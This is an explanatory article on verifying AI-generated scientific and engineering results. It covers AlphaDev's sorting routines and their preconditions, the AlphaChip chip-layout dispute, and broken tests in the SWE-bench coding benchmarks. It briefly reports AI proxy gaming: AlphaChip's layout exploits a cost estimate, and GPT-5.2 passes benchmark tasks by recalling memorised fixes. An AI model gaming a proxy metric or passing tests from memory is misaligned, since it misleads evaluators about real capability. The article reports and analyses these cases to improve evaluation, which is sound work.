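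Krenn and Champion say that it usually takes weeks to work out the physics behind a computer-designed experiment, and the detector took months. By doing this work, the Vienna group not only confirmed one unusual state but also gained a general way to make entangled states, called path identity. Path identity led them to describe experiments as graphs. Later programs used that description to search faster, and the swapping design also came from a program built on it.

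How well a design should be understood before it is accepted depends on what else could reveal an error. For a tabletop experiment, building it is a better test than explaining it, and a failure wastes only one group's time and equipment. LIGO, however, took more than 20 years from the start of construction in 1994 to detect a gravitational wave. It would be irresponsible to start a comparable project only because a simulator gave an unexplained layout a high score. For a project of that size, understanding the design is one of the few affordable ways to find out whether it relies on an effect that is missing from the simulator or modeled incorrectly.

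Krenn and his colleagues also tried to reduce the work needed to explain a design. Their program Theseus, introduced in 2021 and later expanded into PyTheus, draws an experiment as a graph, with a point for each photon path and a line between two points for each source of photon pairs. A set of lines that touches every point exactly once represents a way for all the detectors to fire. In the four-crystal example, the graph is a square with the paths at its corners, and its two pairs of opposite sides correspond to the two successful rows of the table.

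Theseus starts with a graph that has many lines, adjusts their strengths until the graph produces the desired state, and then deletes lines until removing any more would spoil the result. Four paths form six pairs, and two polarizations give each pair four combinations, so a full graph has 24 lines. The four-crystal experiment needs only four of them. According to Scientific American, Krenn's team needed days or even weeks to understand a solution from MELVIN but could understand one from Theseus almost immediately. When Theseus solved a problem about two-dimensional entanglement, the researchers recognized the structure at once and extended it to higher dimensions.

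Pruning the detector designs was harder. Urania automatically removed parts that had little effect, including most of the lasers, but the researchers also had to simplify by hand the three designs that the paper explains in detail. For the one designed to detect merging neutron stars, they accepted half the original sensitivity in exchange for a simpler layout.

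## AlphaDev's sorting code, correct only under a condition

In June 2023, DeepMind published a piece of sorting code produced by AlphaDev, a reinforcement-learning program. The code looked wrong because it seemed to leave out a necessary step, whereas Urania's detectors had looked wrong because they contained parts that nobody could explain. AlphaDev's code was correct, but only for numbers that earlier instructions had already put partly in order.

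### How AlphaDev searched

A library function that sorts a long list usually splits it into shorter and shorter pieces, then sorts the smallest ones with a short routine for three, four or five numbers. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023), the *Nature* paper on AlphaDev, describes a search for better short routines in assembly language, where each instruction makes the processor do one small thing, such as copying a number or comparing two.

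The researchers turned the search into a one-player game. AlphaDev starts with an empty program and adds one instruction per move, using a neural network and a tree search as AlphaGo did. After each move, the evaluator runs the program on test inputs and compares the results with the correctly sorted numbers. The reward depends on correctness and speed. For routines without jumps, the researchers counted instructions instead of measuring running time, because the two were closely correlated.

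The best human-written routine for sorting three numbers had 18 instructions, and AlphaDev found one with 17. It cut the routine for five numbers from 46 instructions to 42 and matched the existing 28 for four numbers.

### The swap and copy moves

The human-written routines were sorting networks. The one for three numbers A, B and C first puts B and C in order, then uses two more comparisons to place A.

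In the old code, these last two comparisons compute the first output as min(A, B, C). AlphaDev's "swap move" computes only min(A, B), which saves an instruction. The two formulas always agree because the earlier comparison has already ensured that B ≤ C. The shorter one looks careless to a reader who overlooks that comparison, since C might then be the smallest.

The "copy move" saves an instruction in a routine that sorts eight numbers by replacing max(B, min(A, C, D)) with max(B, min(A, C)). This works because the preceding steps guarantee that D is at least min(A, C). Without that guarantee, the code can lose a number. If A, B, C and D are 3, 2, 4 and 1, the old formula gives 2 and the new one gives 3, so the 2 disappears from the list.

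The *Nature* paper states both conditions, but *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023), DeepMind's blog post on the work, omits them. Its caption for the swap move says that "you only need min(A,B)". The post also says that the shortcut "looks like a mistake" and compares it to move 37, but it doesn't say that anyone at DeepMind had thought it was a mistake.

### Tunney's test

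Five days later, the programmer Justine Tunney translated the published fragment into code that would run on her computer and named it "move37" (*Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, 2023). When she gave it 3, 1, 2, it returned 2, 1, 3.

Her code uses four storage slots in the processor, called P, Q, R and S. The table shows their contents, in that order, as the code runs on each of the six orderings of 1, 2 and 3. The first and last rows each cover three instructions.

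| Instruction | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load the numbers into P, Q and R | 1 2 3 – | 1 3 2 – | 2 1 3 – | 2 3 1 – | 3 1 2 – | 3 2 1 – |
| Copy R to S | 1 2 3 3 | 1 3 2 2 | 2 1 3 3 | 2 3 1 1 | 3 1 2 2 | 3 2 1 1 |
| Compare R with P | greater | greater | greater | smaller | smaller | smaller |
| If greater, copy P to R | 1 2 1 3 | 1 3 1 2 | 2 1 2 3 | 2 3 1 1 | 3 1 2 2 | 3 2 1 1 |
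| If smaller, copy P to S | 1 2 1 3 | 1 3 1 2 | 2 1 2 3 | 2 3 1 2 | 3 1 2 3 | 3 2 1 3 |
| Compare Q with S | smaller | greater | smaller | greater | smaller | smaller |
| If greater, copy Q to P | 1 2 1 3 | 3 3 1 2 | 2 1 2 3 | 3 3 1 2 | 3 1 2 3 | 3 2 1 3 |
| If greater, copy S to Q | 1 2 1 3 | 3 2 1 2 | 2 1 2 3 | 3 2 1 2 | 3 1 2 3 | 3 2 1 3 |
| Write out R, Q and P | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

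The fragment correctly sorts the three orderings in which the second number is larger than the third, and fails on the other three. In two of the failures, the 3 is lost because its only remaining copy is in S, which the code never writes out. With 3, 1, 2, no number is lost, but the 1 and the 2 stay in the wrong order because the code never compares the second number with the third.

Tunney found an explanation in the C++ version, which DeepMind had contributed to LLVM, an open-source collection of programming tools. According to a comment there, the function assumes that two of its three inputs are already in order. The fragment was only part of a sorting routine. She wrote a complete routine with the missing comparison, and it worked. By her account, she had been confused only "for the briefest of moments".

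She also pointed out the instruction that AlphaDev had removed from the complete routine, a copy that never affects the result. Here *s* is the smaller of B and C, and *l* is the larger. Before its last comparison, the old code computes *m* = min(A, *l*) and copies it into the slot for the first output, which still holds A. If *m* is at least *s*, a later instruction overwrites that slot with *s*. If *m* is less than *s*, it is also less than *l*, so *m* must be A, which is already in the slot.

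### Why 3, 1, 2 should have worked

The missing comparison does not fully explain Tunney's result. The paper's condition is that the second number is no larger than the third, and 3, 1, 2 already meets it. According to the paper's formulas, the three outputs should be:

- min(3, 1) = 1
- max(min(3, 2), 1) = 2
- max(3, 2) = 3

Tunney's version needed the second and third numbers in the opposite order, probably because of how she translated the comparisons. In the paper's supplement, comparing P with R gives "greater" when P is larger, but in the assembly syntax Tunney used, a comparison written in the same order gives "greater" when R is larger. Under the supplement's definition, her instructions would leave 1, 2 and 3 in P, Q and R.

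So the blog post had left out the condition, and the test had a separate error. Tunney wrote that the paper had not explained the fragment's role either, but the paper does explain it in the passage on the swap move.

She could have found both problems by running the old, trusted code through the same test. The next table uses the paper's formulas for the last two comparisons.

| Input | Old code | AlphaDev's swap move |
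|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 |

The old code also fails when run alone, on two of the six orderings, compared with three for AlphaDev's version. Both are correct whenever the second number is no larger than the third, which is the only case they receive in the complete routine. With the comparisons reversed, as in Tunney's translation, the old code would also have turned 3, 1, 2 into 2, 1, 3, so her test couldn't have shown that AlphaDev had broken anything.

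A failed test counts against a result only if the input meets the result's preconditions, the conditions under which it is supposed to work. Publishing a code fragment without its precondition makes a false rejection more likely, because a careful reader who tests it will see it fail.

### How DeepMind checked the complete routines

The complete three-number routine has no precondition, so it has to sort every input. It only compares and moves numbers, so its behaviour depends only on their relative order. Three numbers can come in 13 orders: six with all different, six with exactly two equal, and one with all equal. Mankowitz and colleagues tested candidates on every such order, of which there are 75 for four numbers and 541 for five. They also released exhaustive tests with the finished code. Including ties was important because Tunney's fragment turns 1, 2, 2 into 1, 2, 1, an error that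 a test on the six orderings of 1, 2 and 3 would miss.

Eight numbers can be ordered in 545,835 ways, counting ties. Researchers can check a sorting network using only zeros and ones, which would reduce the number of test inputs to 256, but the theorem that allows this doesn't hold for all assembly programs. The supplement includes a 26-instruction program that correctly sorts all 16 sequences of four zeros and ones. It is two instructions shorter than the best known routine for four numbers, so it could have passed for a record, but it turns 4, 3, 2, 1 into 2, 2, 3, 4. For the larger routines, the researchers therefore restricted the search to a class of programs for which they had proved that testing with zeros and ones was enough.

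The evidence was weaker for another of AlphaDev's programs, which unpacks numbers stored in Google's Protocol Buffer format. It ran about three times as fast as the human version, but the evaluator checked it on only 80 inputs, chosen to cover common uses.

DeepMind's staff translated the sorting routines from assembly into C++ to put them into LLVM's C++ library, and the translation could have introduced new errors. Gelmi (2022) submitted *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* for review on 24 January 2022 and disclosed that the code came from reinforcement learning. Klauser (2022), in a message of the same title, recorded its acceptance on 8 April, along with changes to the library's test files. The complete code had been in the library for 14 months when Tunney tried her fragment. LLVM's change log for August 2024 describes a clean-up that kept the sorting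 free of jumps where possible.

### How much the routines help

None of the published criticism discussed here includes a list that the complete routines sort wrongly. The critics dispute how useful and how original the routines are.

DeepMind reported improvements of up to 70 per cent when sorting five numbers and about 1.7 per cent when sorting more than 250,000. The supplement gives the change in running time for each processor and type of number, and a selection follows. A minus sign means the new code was faster.

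| Numbers in the list | Intel Skylake, whole numbers | ARMv8, whole numbers | AMD Zen 2, whole numbers | Intel Skylake, decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −55.2% | −51.0% | −60.2% | −60.7% |
| 4 | −63.9% | −57.5% | −69.9% | −69.2% |
| 5 | −70.9% | −61.0% | −69.7% | −71.1% |
| 16 | −9.1% | −4.6% | −2.7% | +2.1% |
| 262,144 | −1.0% | −1.7% | no clear change | +1.2% |

Mankowitz and colleagues credit these gains both to the swap move and to code without jumps. A processor predicts which way a jump will go and loses time when the prediction is wrong. Avoiding jumps was probably the main cause, because for four numbers AlphaDev saved no instructions over the human sorting network, yet the library's running time still fell by more than half. Putting the human-written network into the library might have sped it up nearly as much.

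The researchers argue that small gains matter because, by their estimate, computers call these routines trillions of times a day. The benchmark times must be per number, since no processor could sort 262,144 numbers in 61 nanoseconds. On the Intel chip, the time to sort five whole numbers fell from 6.79 to 1.98 nanoseconds per number, which saves about 24 nanoseconds per call. A trillion calls would save about 24,000 seconds, or less than seven hours on a single processor core. That saving is worth having in a free library, but it is small for the whole world's computers.

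Other tests found smaller benefits or none. Tunney put C versions of the routines into her own sorting function, which processed 255 megabytes per second with them and 275 without. Google's vqsort, which works on several numbers at once, reached 1,155 on the same computer. She still thought DeepMind's ideas had merit and praised the effort to shrink code. In *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025), adding the routines for three to five numbers to quicksort, a common sorting method, made almost no difference on randomly ordered lists. Adding those for three to eight made it about 1.25 times as fast on lists of 10,000 numbers, but the advantage shrank on longer lists. On already sorted lists, the speedup reached about 1.5 times. These experiments didn't use LLVM's own sorting function, so they don't contradict DeepMind's measurements,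 but they show how much the benefit depends on the surrounding code and the data.

The three-number routine was not the fastest possible either. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives a plain C++ version that some compilers turn into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. It ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast, depending on the compiler and processor. Neri thought someone had very likely written it before. A shorter program isn't always faster. The supplement gives an example in which AlphaDev's 29-instruction solution to a programming-contest problem ran faster than a human's 13-instruction solution.

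Neri also challenged the paper's claim that a search through roughly 10³² programs had proved that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. He gave one with 14 instructions, which uses a loop, and one with 15, which avoids jumps by looking up the answer in a small table. The claim, which the paper stated without conditions, is therefore false. It may still be true of the programs that DeepMind considered, because AlphaDev used only a subset of the processor's instructions and followed rules that excluded some legal programs.

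## Google's chip-layout system and the dispute over its results

Anyone with a computer could test AlphaDev's sorting code, but Google's chip-layout system is much harder to check because Google keeps most of the chips secret and judging a layout requires commercial design software. Google says the system, which it named AlphaChip in 2024, outperforms human experts, and it has used the layouts in its own processors. Critics say older methods produce better layouts with far less computing. The dispute is still open, and the inventors think outsiders have been too suspicious, while the critics think the field was too trusting.

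### Placing macros and estimating the cost

Designers divide a chip into dozens of blocks. A block may contain a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memory arrays, and millions of standard cells, which are tiny logic gates. Macro placement means positioning the macros without overlap, leaving room for the cells and wires. Poor positions lead to long wires, which use more power and delay signals.

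Commercial software can evaluate a layout properly by placing the cells, routing the wires and calculating when each signal arrives, but this can take up to 72 hours. Reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of examples. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, the *Nature* paper that described the system, therefore trained it on a quick estimate:

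cost = wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density

Congestion estimates how crowded the wiring will be in the worst parts of the block, density measures how tightly the components are packed, and λ and γ are fixed weights. To estimate a wire's length, the program draws the smallest rectangle around all the points the wire must connect, then adds the rectangle's width and height. If the points are at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 6), the rectangle is 3 wide and 5 high, so the estimate is 8. *DiversePlace* (2026), which presents a newer layout program, notes that learning-based systems still commonly use this estimate because the final measurements take too much computation to run during training.

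The system places one macro at a time on a grid, starting with the largest. A simpler method then spreads out clusters of standard cells, the program computes the layout's cost, and training makes choices that lead to a low cost more likely. The cost formula leaves out timing, so a layout can lower its cost by slightly shortening a thousand unimportant wires while lengthening the one that limits the chip's speed.

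Some of the layouts look strange. Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, an investor's page about the company that Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini now run, describes curved and doughnut-shaped arrangements that human designers would not have risked. It says these arrangements shortened the wires and compares them to move 37. In *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), Igor Markov, a specialist in chip layout, attributes some of the unusual spacing to the coarse grid, which he argues pushes macros apart and breaks up the open areas that cells need.

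### The claims in *Nature* and the engineers who hesitated

Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that in under six hours their system produced layouts "superior or comparable" to human ones in all key metrics. They trained it on 20 blocks of Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), a processor for AI, then tested it on five other blocks. The table compares its layouts with those Google's engineers made over several months. "Worst delay" is how late the slowest signal arrives, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and "total delay" is the sum of the lateness, in nanoseconds. Lower numbers are better throughout.

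| Block | Worst delay, engineers | Worst delay, system | Total delay, engineers | Total delay, system | Wire, engineers | Wire, system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | 84 | 47.6 | 23.3 | 51.1 m | 51.3 m |
| 2 | 75 | 59 | 98.1 | 170.0 | 62.9 m | 59.1 m |
| 3 | 18 | 11 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 20.7 m | 20.8 m |
| 4 | 58 | 52 | 17.9 | 0.7 | 29.2 m | 28.5 m |
| 5 | 107 | 68 | 97.2 | 141.0 | 38.0 m | 36.6 m |

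The system's layouts had the smaller worst delay in all five blocks but the larger total delay in three. Their wires were 2 to 6 per cent shorter in three blocks and about the same length in the other two. Mirhoseini and colleagues treat timing as a limit to stay within rather than a quantity to minimize, and by that standard both sets of layouts were usable.

The first people to doubt the layouts worked at Google. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) recall that they "had to work for a long time to build enough trust" before the TPU team would use the layouts, even when the system was already beating human experts on the metrics. They consider this caution reasonable because the team had to deliver reliable chips. They don't say how long it took to build that trust or what changed the engineers' minds, but they describe a blind study from May 2020. By August, Google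 had put ten of the layouts into the final design of a chip called TPU v5e.

In that study, the engineer responsible for each of 20 TPU blocks ranked anonymous layouts by their final metrics, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. The system beat one leading commercial program on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another, it won 15, lost 1 and tied 4. If the system and the first program were equally good, the system would win at least 13 of the 17 blocks that weren't tied only about 2.5 per cent of the time, so luck probably doesn't explain the result. This is the best evidence the inventors have offered, because the rankings were blind and based on final measurements. But nobody outside Google can examine it, because the blocks are secret and the software licences forbid public comparisons. Goldie and colleagues also don't say whether the system had trained on any of the 20 blocks.

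### The San Diego tests

Andrew Kahng, a chip-design professor at the University of California, San Diego, was not hostile at first. In June 2021, The Stack cited him as support for the breakthrough's importance. Google released part of the code in January 2022, and Kahng's group rebuilt missing pieces to test it. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) presented their results at a conference, then repeated the work with newer chips and more computing power. A journal accepted the new version, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025.

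They compared Google's system with human designers, a commercial program from Cadence, and simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Simulated annealing starts with a complete layout and repeatedly moves or swaps macros. It sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck, but less often as the search goes on. In the updated test, 80 annealing runs ran at once, and the program periodically replaced the weaker layouts with copies of the best eight.

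Goldie and colleagues had argued that the 2023 test severely weakened their method. They objected mainly that the San Diego group had skipped pre-training, in which the system practices on other chips and improves with experience. They compared this to judging a version of AlphaGo that had never seen a game of Go. The table shows how far the updated test addressed their objections.

| | 2023 test | Updated test | *Nature* paper, according to Google's authors |
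|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | none | Google's released model | 20 TPU blocks |
| Programs collecting experience | 26 | 256 | 512 |
| Graphics processors | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Rounds of training | 200 | up to 400 | not comparable |
| Chip generation | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm | below 7 nm |

Cheng and colleagues originally omitted pre-training because Google's own instructions said that training from scratch gave results as good as or better than those in the paper, and because no pre-trained model was available. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the release of one only in 2024. They also cite a 2022 paper by Google researchers to argue that using more data-collecting programs only makes training faster, and that eight processors are enough if each training step uses the recommended amount of data.

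The updated setup is still smaller than Google's, but it produced a better result than one Google had published for a 7 nm version of Ariane, an open-source processor. Google's result works out at a cost of 0.787, and Cheng and colleagues reached 0.761 with Google's pre-trained model, so it is unlikely that they were running the program badly.

The next table gives some of their results on two designs in a 7 nm research process. The figures are final measurements from Cadence's software, and the last column is for the larger design, BlackParrot.

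| Method | Ariane, wire | Ariane, total delay | BlackParrot, wire | BlackParrot, total delay | Time to place macros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 1.01 m | 105 ns | 8.88 m | 1,449 ns | 58 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.89 m | 141 ns | 7.27 m | 425 ns | 10 hours |
| Cadence's program | 0.84 m | 146 ns | 6.10 m | 240 ns | 39 minutes |
| Human designers | 1.18 m | 82 ns | 6.52 m | 357 ns | under 12 hours |

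AlphaChip did respectably on the small design and badly on the large one. Simulated annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of nine combinations of design and manufacturing process. Timing was closer, and Cheng and colleagues write that AlphaChip had the smaller total delay in six of the nine, though their table shows five.

At the quoted cloud prices, the AlphaChip run on BlackParrot would cost about $1,900 and the annealing run about $31. Both sums are trivial for a company developing a new processor, so layout quality matters more than cost.

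Goldie and colleagues also objected to the comparison with Cadence's program because the program was closed-source and released years after their method. Cheng and colleagues answered by running versions 19.1, 20.1 and 21.1 on Ariane. All three produced shorter wires than AlphaChip, and the two older versions predate the *Nature* paper.

The critics' new evidence supported Google on one point. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues found that Google's system produced wires up to 10 per cent shorter when an earlier step used component positions from commercial software. Markov treated these positions as an important undisclosed aid. Goldie and colleagues replied that removing them did not worsen the results on a TPU block. The updated San Diego test, which used newer code and a different manufacturing process, also found no benefit from them.

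### Noise and a misleading estimate

The *Nature* paper gave results for only five blocks, and Markov doubted that this was enough for measurements as noisy as timing. Cheng and colleagues later trained the system from scratch nine times on the 7 nm Ariane. Total delay ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds, and the worst delay had a standard deviation of about 30 picoseconds. In the *Nature* table, the system's advantage in worst delay was at most 16 picoseconds in three of the five blocks. This shows why repeated runs were needed, but it does not prove those gains were luck, because the chips and stages of measurement differ.

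In the same experiment, ten runs of simulated annealing produced wires 11 per cent shorter on average than the nine runs of Google's system. That gap is about 21 standard errors, compared with only about two for total delay, so the evidence about wire length is clearer. These repeated runs did not use pre-training, however, so they do not measure how much the pre-trained version's results vary.

Critics also say that the cost estimate poorly predicts the quality of the finished chip. Cheng and colleagues took 30 layouts of Ariane with low estimates and ranked them by the estimate and by each final measurement. They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.40 for wire length, so the rankings agreed on about 70 per cent of pairs. For total delay it was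 0.09, so they agreed on about 55 per cent, slightly more than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

When the 2023 version of this study found similarly weak correlations, Goldie and colleagues replied that the correlations were still mostly positive, and that machine learning often succeeds with imperfect training signals. They also objected that the critics had excluded high-cost layouts, which can make a correlation look weaker. This is a fair point about the estimate's overall value. But late in a search, the optimizer chooses among layouts that are already good, and the estimate gave little help with timing among those.

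The estimate was badly misleading for BlackParrot. It gave the human layout a cost of 1.186 and AlphaChip's a cost of 0.908, because it penalized the human layout for density and congestion. The finished layouts had similar numbers of wiring violations, but the human one used 27 per cent less wire and had about a quarter of the total delay. Someone who trusted the estimate would have rejected the better chip, so AlphaChip's layout is a mild exploit of the estimate.

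### The private study and the interests on each side

Another group at Google had challenged the system in a manuscript called "Stronger Baselines". According to Markov, "Stronger Baselines" improved the simulated annealing used in the *Nature* paper and compared it with Google's system on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public designs from 2004. He reports that Google's system lost by about 20 per cent in estimated wire length on the public designs.

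Google declined to publish the manuscript in 2022. Goldie and colleagues quote a sworn statement that an internal committee found the manuscript's conclusions "not scientifically backed by the experiments". They say they gave the committee short scripts with which their system beat the improved annealing. Outsiders cannot resolve the part of this disagreement about TPU blocks because they do not have them.

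Nearly everyone in the argument has something at stake. Goldie and Mirhoseini are defending their best-known work and now have a chip-design company, while Google uses the layouts in a product worth billions of dollars. Markov had worked on chip layout for more than 20 years, according to the preprint of his critique (Markov, 2023). Goldie and colleagues point out that he was a senior employee of Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and that he cited "Stronger Baselines" as a separate evaluation without disclosing that he had co-written it. Cheng and Kahng helped create RePlAce, a layout program that the *Nature* paper claimed to beat. These interests are reasons to ask for data, but they do not show which results are wrong.

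A Google researcher also alleged fraud in a lawsuit over his dismissal. Goldie and colleagues deny misconduct and cite an investigator's statement that the researcher had admitted having no evidence for his suspicion. The outcome of the lawsuit would not settle which method makes better layouts.

### What *Nature* decided

*Nature* published the paper in June 2021. In September 2023, it added a warning that the performance claims were in question and began a second peer review. The researcher who had written a commentary to accompany the paper retracted that commentary. A year later, *Nature* removed the warning and published an addendum by the inventors with more detail about the method.

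Goldie and colleagues regard this as vindication. They quote a private message in which a *Nature* editor wrote that "there is little that actually needs correcting". Markov says that the addendum mainly repeated earlier arguments and added results for one more secret block. The journal found no grounds to retract the paper or issue a formal correction, but its decision is no substitute for an experiment by people who can run the competing methods on the same chips.

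### Using a layout and rerunning a test

Goldie and colleagues report that Google put 10 AlphaChip layouts into TPU v5e, 15 into v5p and 25 into Trillium, the next generation. Google also adopted seven for its Axion processor, and the chip company MediaTek says it has extended the method for its own designs. Goldie and colleagues argue that Google would not weaken a multi-billion-dollar project to support a research paper.

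That argument has force because engineers responsible for a chip have good reason to reject bad layouts and can measure things that outsiders never see. Their growing use of the system is evidence that the layouts work and that the TPU team finds them useful. But it does not show what simulated annealing or the best commercial program would have achieved on the same blocks. Loon's record flight to Peru likewise did not show what another method would have achieved. Markov suggests that Google may have used an inferior in-house tool, a practice known as "dogfooding", on blocks that don't limit the chip's speed. He has no direct evidence that this happened, and Goldie and colleagues call the suggestion absurd.

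The published measure of success in production is also incomplete. A chart from Google DeepMind shows how much the system shortened wires compared with the TPU team's own layouts. Wire length is one of the things the system optimizes, so the chart does not show whether the system's estimate of layout quality left out something more important.

Cheng and colleagues' open rerun supplies the missing comparison. They have released their scripts and test designs, and other researchers have reproduced their annealing results. The rerun's weakness is that its public designs may differ from a modern TPU in ways that favour other methods. The 7 nm process it uses is an academic model, and Google's public version of Ariane lacks the timing data needed for a full evaluation. The 2023 test was harder to repeat. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the processed circuit descriptions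 and never received them.

So far, the open evidence favours the critics on public designs, especially large ones. The claim about TPUs rests on evidence that only Google can inspect. Google says another of its teams reproduced the *Nature* results before releasing the code. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful reproduction by outsiders. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) still treats matching experts as a goal for the field.

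### Evidence that could settle it

Google could answer part of the question without revealing secrets. Its engineers could run AlphaChip on the San Diego designs with whatever pre-training and computing power they consider proper, then publish the macro positions. Anyone with a Cadence licence could evaluate them with the released scripts. If the layouts beat those from annealing and the commercial program over several runs, the critics' negative results were probably due to how they ran AlphaChip. If the layouts were worse again, Google could no longer blame the setup, though it could still argue that TPU blocks are different.

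Testing that claim requires the TPU blocks themselves. Google could give an independent laboratory a selection of blocks under a confidentiality agreement, including large ones and ones that limit the chip's speed. The laboratory would have to choose blocks that AlphaChip had not trained on. Each method would get the same time or budget and several runs, and engineers would compare the finished designs without knowing which method had made them. Cadence and Synopsys would need to allow publication of the results. Cadence has already let the San Diego group publish its scripts, and the laboratory could report percentage differences without describing the blocks.

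If the inventors are right, distrust may have kept other companies from using a method that makes better chips. Goldie and colleagues say they wrote their reply to prevent that harm. If the critics are right, researchers have spent five years building on a method that an improved version of a 1980s algorithm could beat.

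## Correct code and answers that benchmarks marked wrong

Reviewers can count the bad tests in a benchmark, whereas nobody outside Google can count how often its engineers turned down a good chip layout. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with automatic scoring, which AI developers use to compare their models. They score thousands of answers with the same tests or answer key, so one badly written test can reject good answers from every model. In 2026, reviewers checked three well-known benchmarks and found faults in a large share of the problems.

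### Repairs that failed because of a name

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. Each is based on a fault that a user reported and a programmer fixed. A model is given the report and the code from before the fix, then writes its own change. The evaluator runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some of these failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it. The rest should pass both before and after, and are there to check that the change hasn't broken other features. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

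The programmer's tests may accept only one particular fix and fail another that works equally well. OpenAI tried to remove such cases when it assembled the set in 2024, by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping only 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second review, covering 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked the problems they flagged.

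The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 per cent). In 49, the tests required particular details of the code that the description didn't mention. In 26, the tests covered features outside the description. The remaining seven had other faults.

One of the flawed tasks came from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of other programs, and a user had reported that it ignored type hints, which are notes stating what kind of value a variable holds. The original programmer fixed this with the help of a new function called `get_annotation`. The report never mentions that name, but the test file imports the function by name. A correct repair can therefore fail as follows:

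1. A model writes code that reads the type hints and adds them to the diagram. It calls its function `read_hint`. (This name is invented.)
2. The evaluator loads the test file, which tries to import `get_annotation`.
3. Python finds no function with that name and stops with an import error.
4. None of the tests in the file run, so the evaluator records a failure.

The diagram may be exactly what the user wanted, but no test has checked it. The unstated condition here was in the test, rather than on the code's input as in AlphaDev's published fragment. An engineer who read the error message would see that a name was missing, not that the diagram was wrong, but an automatic score is zero in either case.

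In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover more than the description asks for. A function that solves equations in modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division matters, was missing the solution zero, and the description asks only for that repair. But the original programmer had fixed three faults in the same change, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often made the requested repair but failed the tests for the other two faults.

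### What the 59.4 per cent covers

The reviewers chose those 138 tasks because o3 often failed them, so the figure does not apply to all 500. The 82 flawed tasks are at least 16.4 per cent of the whole set, a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. Tasks that o3 solved reliably are less likely to have impossible tests, but some may have lax tests that let poor repairs through.

Even with 16.4 per cent of the tasks flawed, the scores gave a distorted picture of progress. The best published score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. A model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6 per cent. Anyone who saw scores levelling off near 81 might have concluded that the models were reaching their limits, when flawed tests accounted for much of the remaining gap.

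Some models passed flawed tests, but often for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included a recollection that the software had added this parameter around version 4.1. Every model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. A pass on such a task was better evidence that the model had seen the answer than that it could program.

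The faulty tests had been in use for about eighteen months when OpenAI stopped reporting the scores. The harm went beyond unfair rankings because the company also uses coding results in its safety decisions. A benchmark that rejects correct code can make a model look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it is.

### Strict and lax tests in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated these and classed 200 as broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Five software engineers reviewed each of the 286, and this review classed 249 as broken, or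 34.1 per cent. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

The estimate combines faults that have opposite effects. Tests that insist on unstated details reject good code, as in the Pylint task, and so do tests for requirements that the description leaves out. Tests that check too little accept incomplete code. The engineers chose this last fault as the main one in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, about 69 tasks, while the agents did so in only 4.1 per cent, about 30. Lax tests may be harder to notice because the result is a pass, which gives nobody a reason to look again. (Some descriptions were also misleading and pointed models towards the wrong behaviour.)

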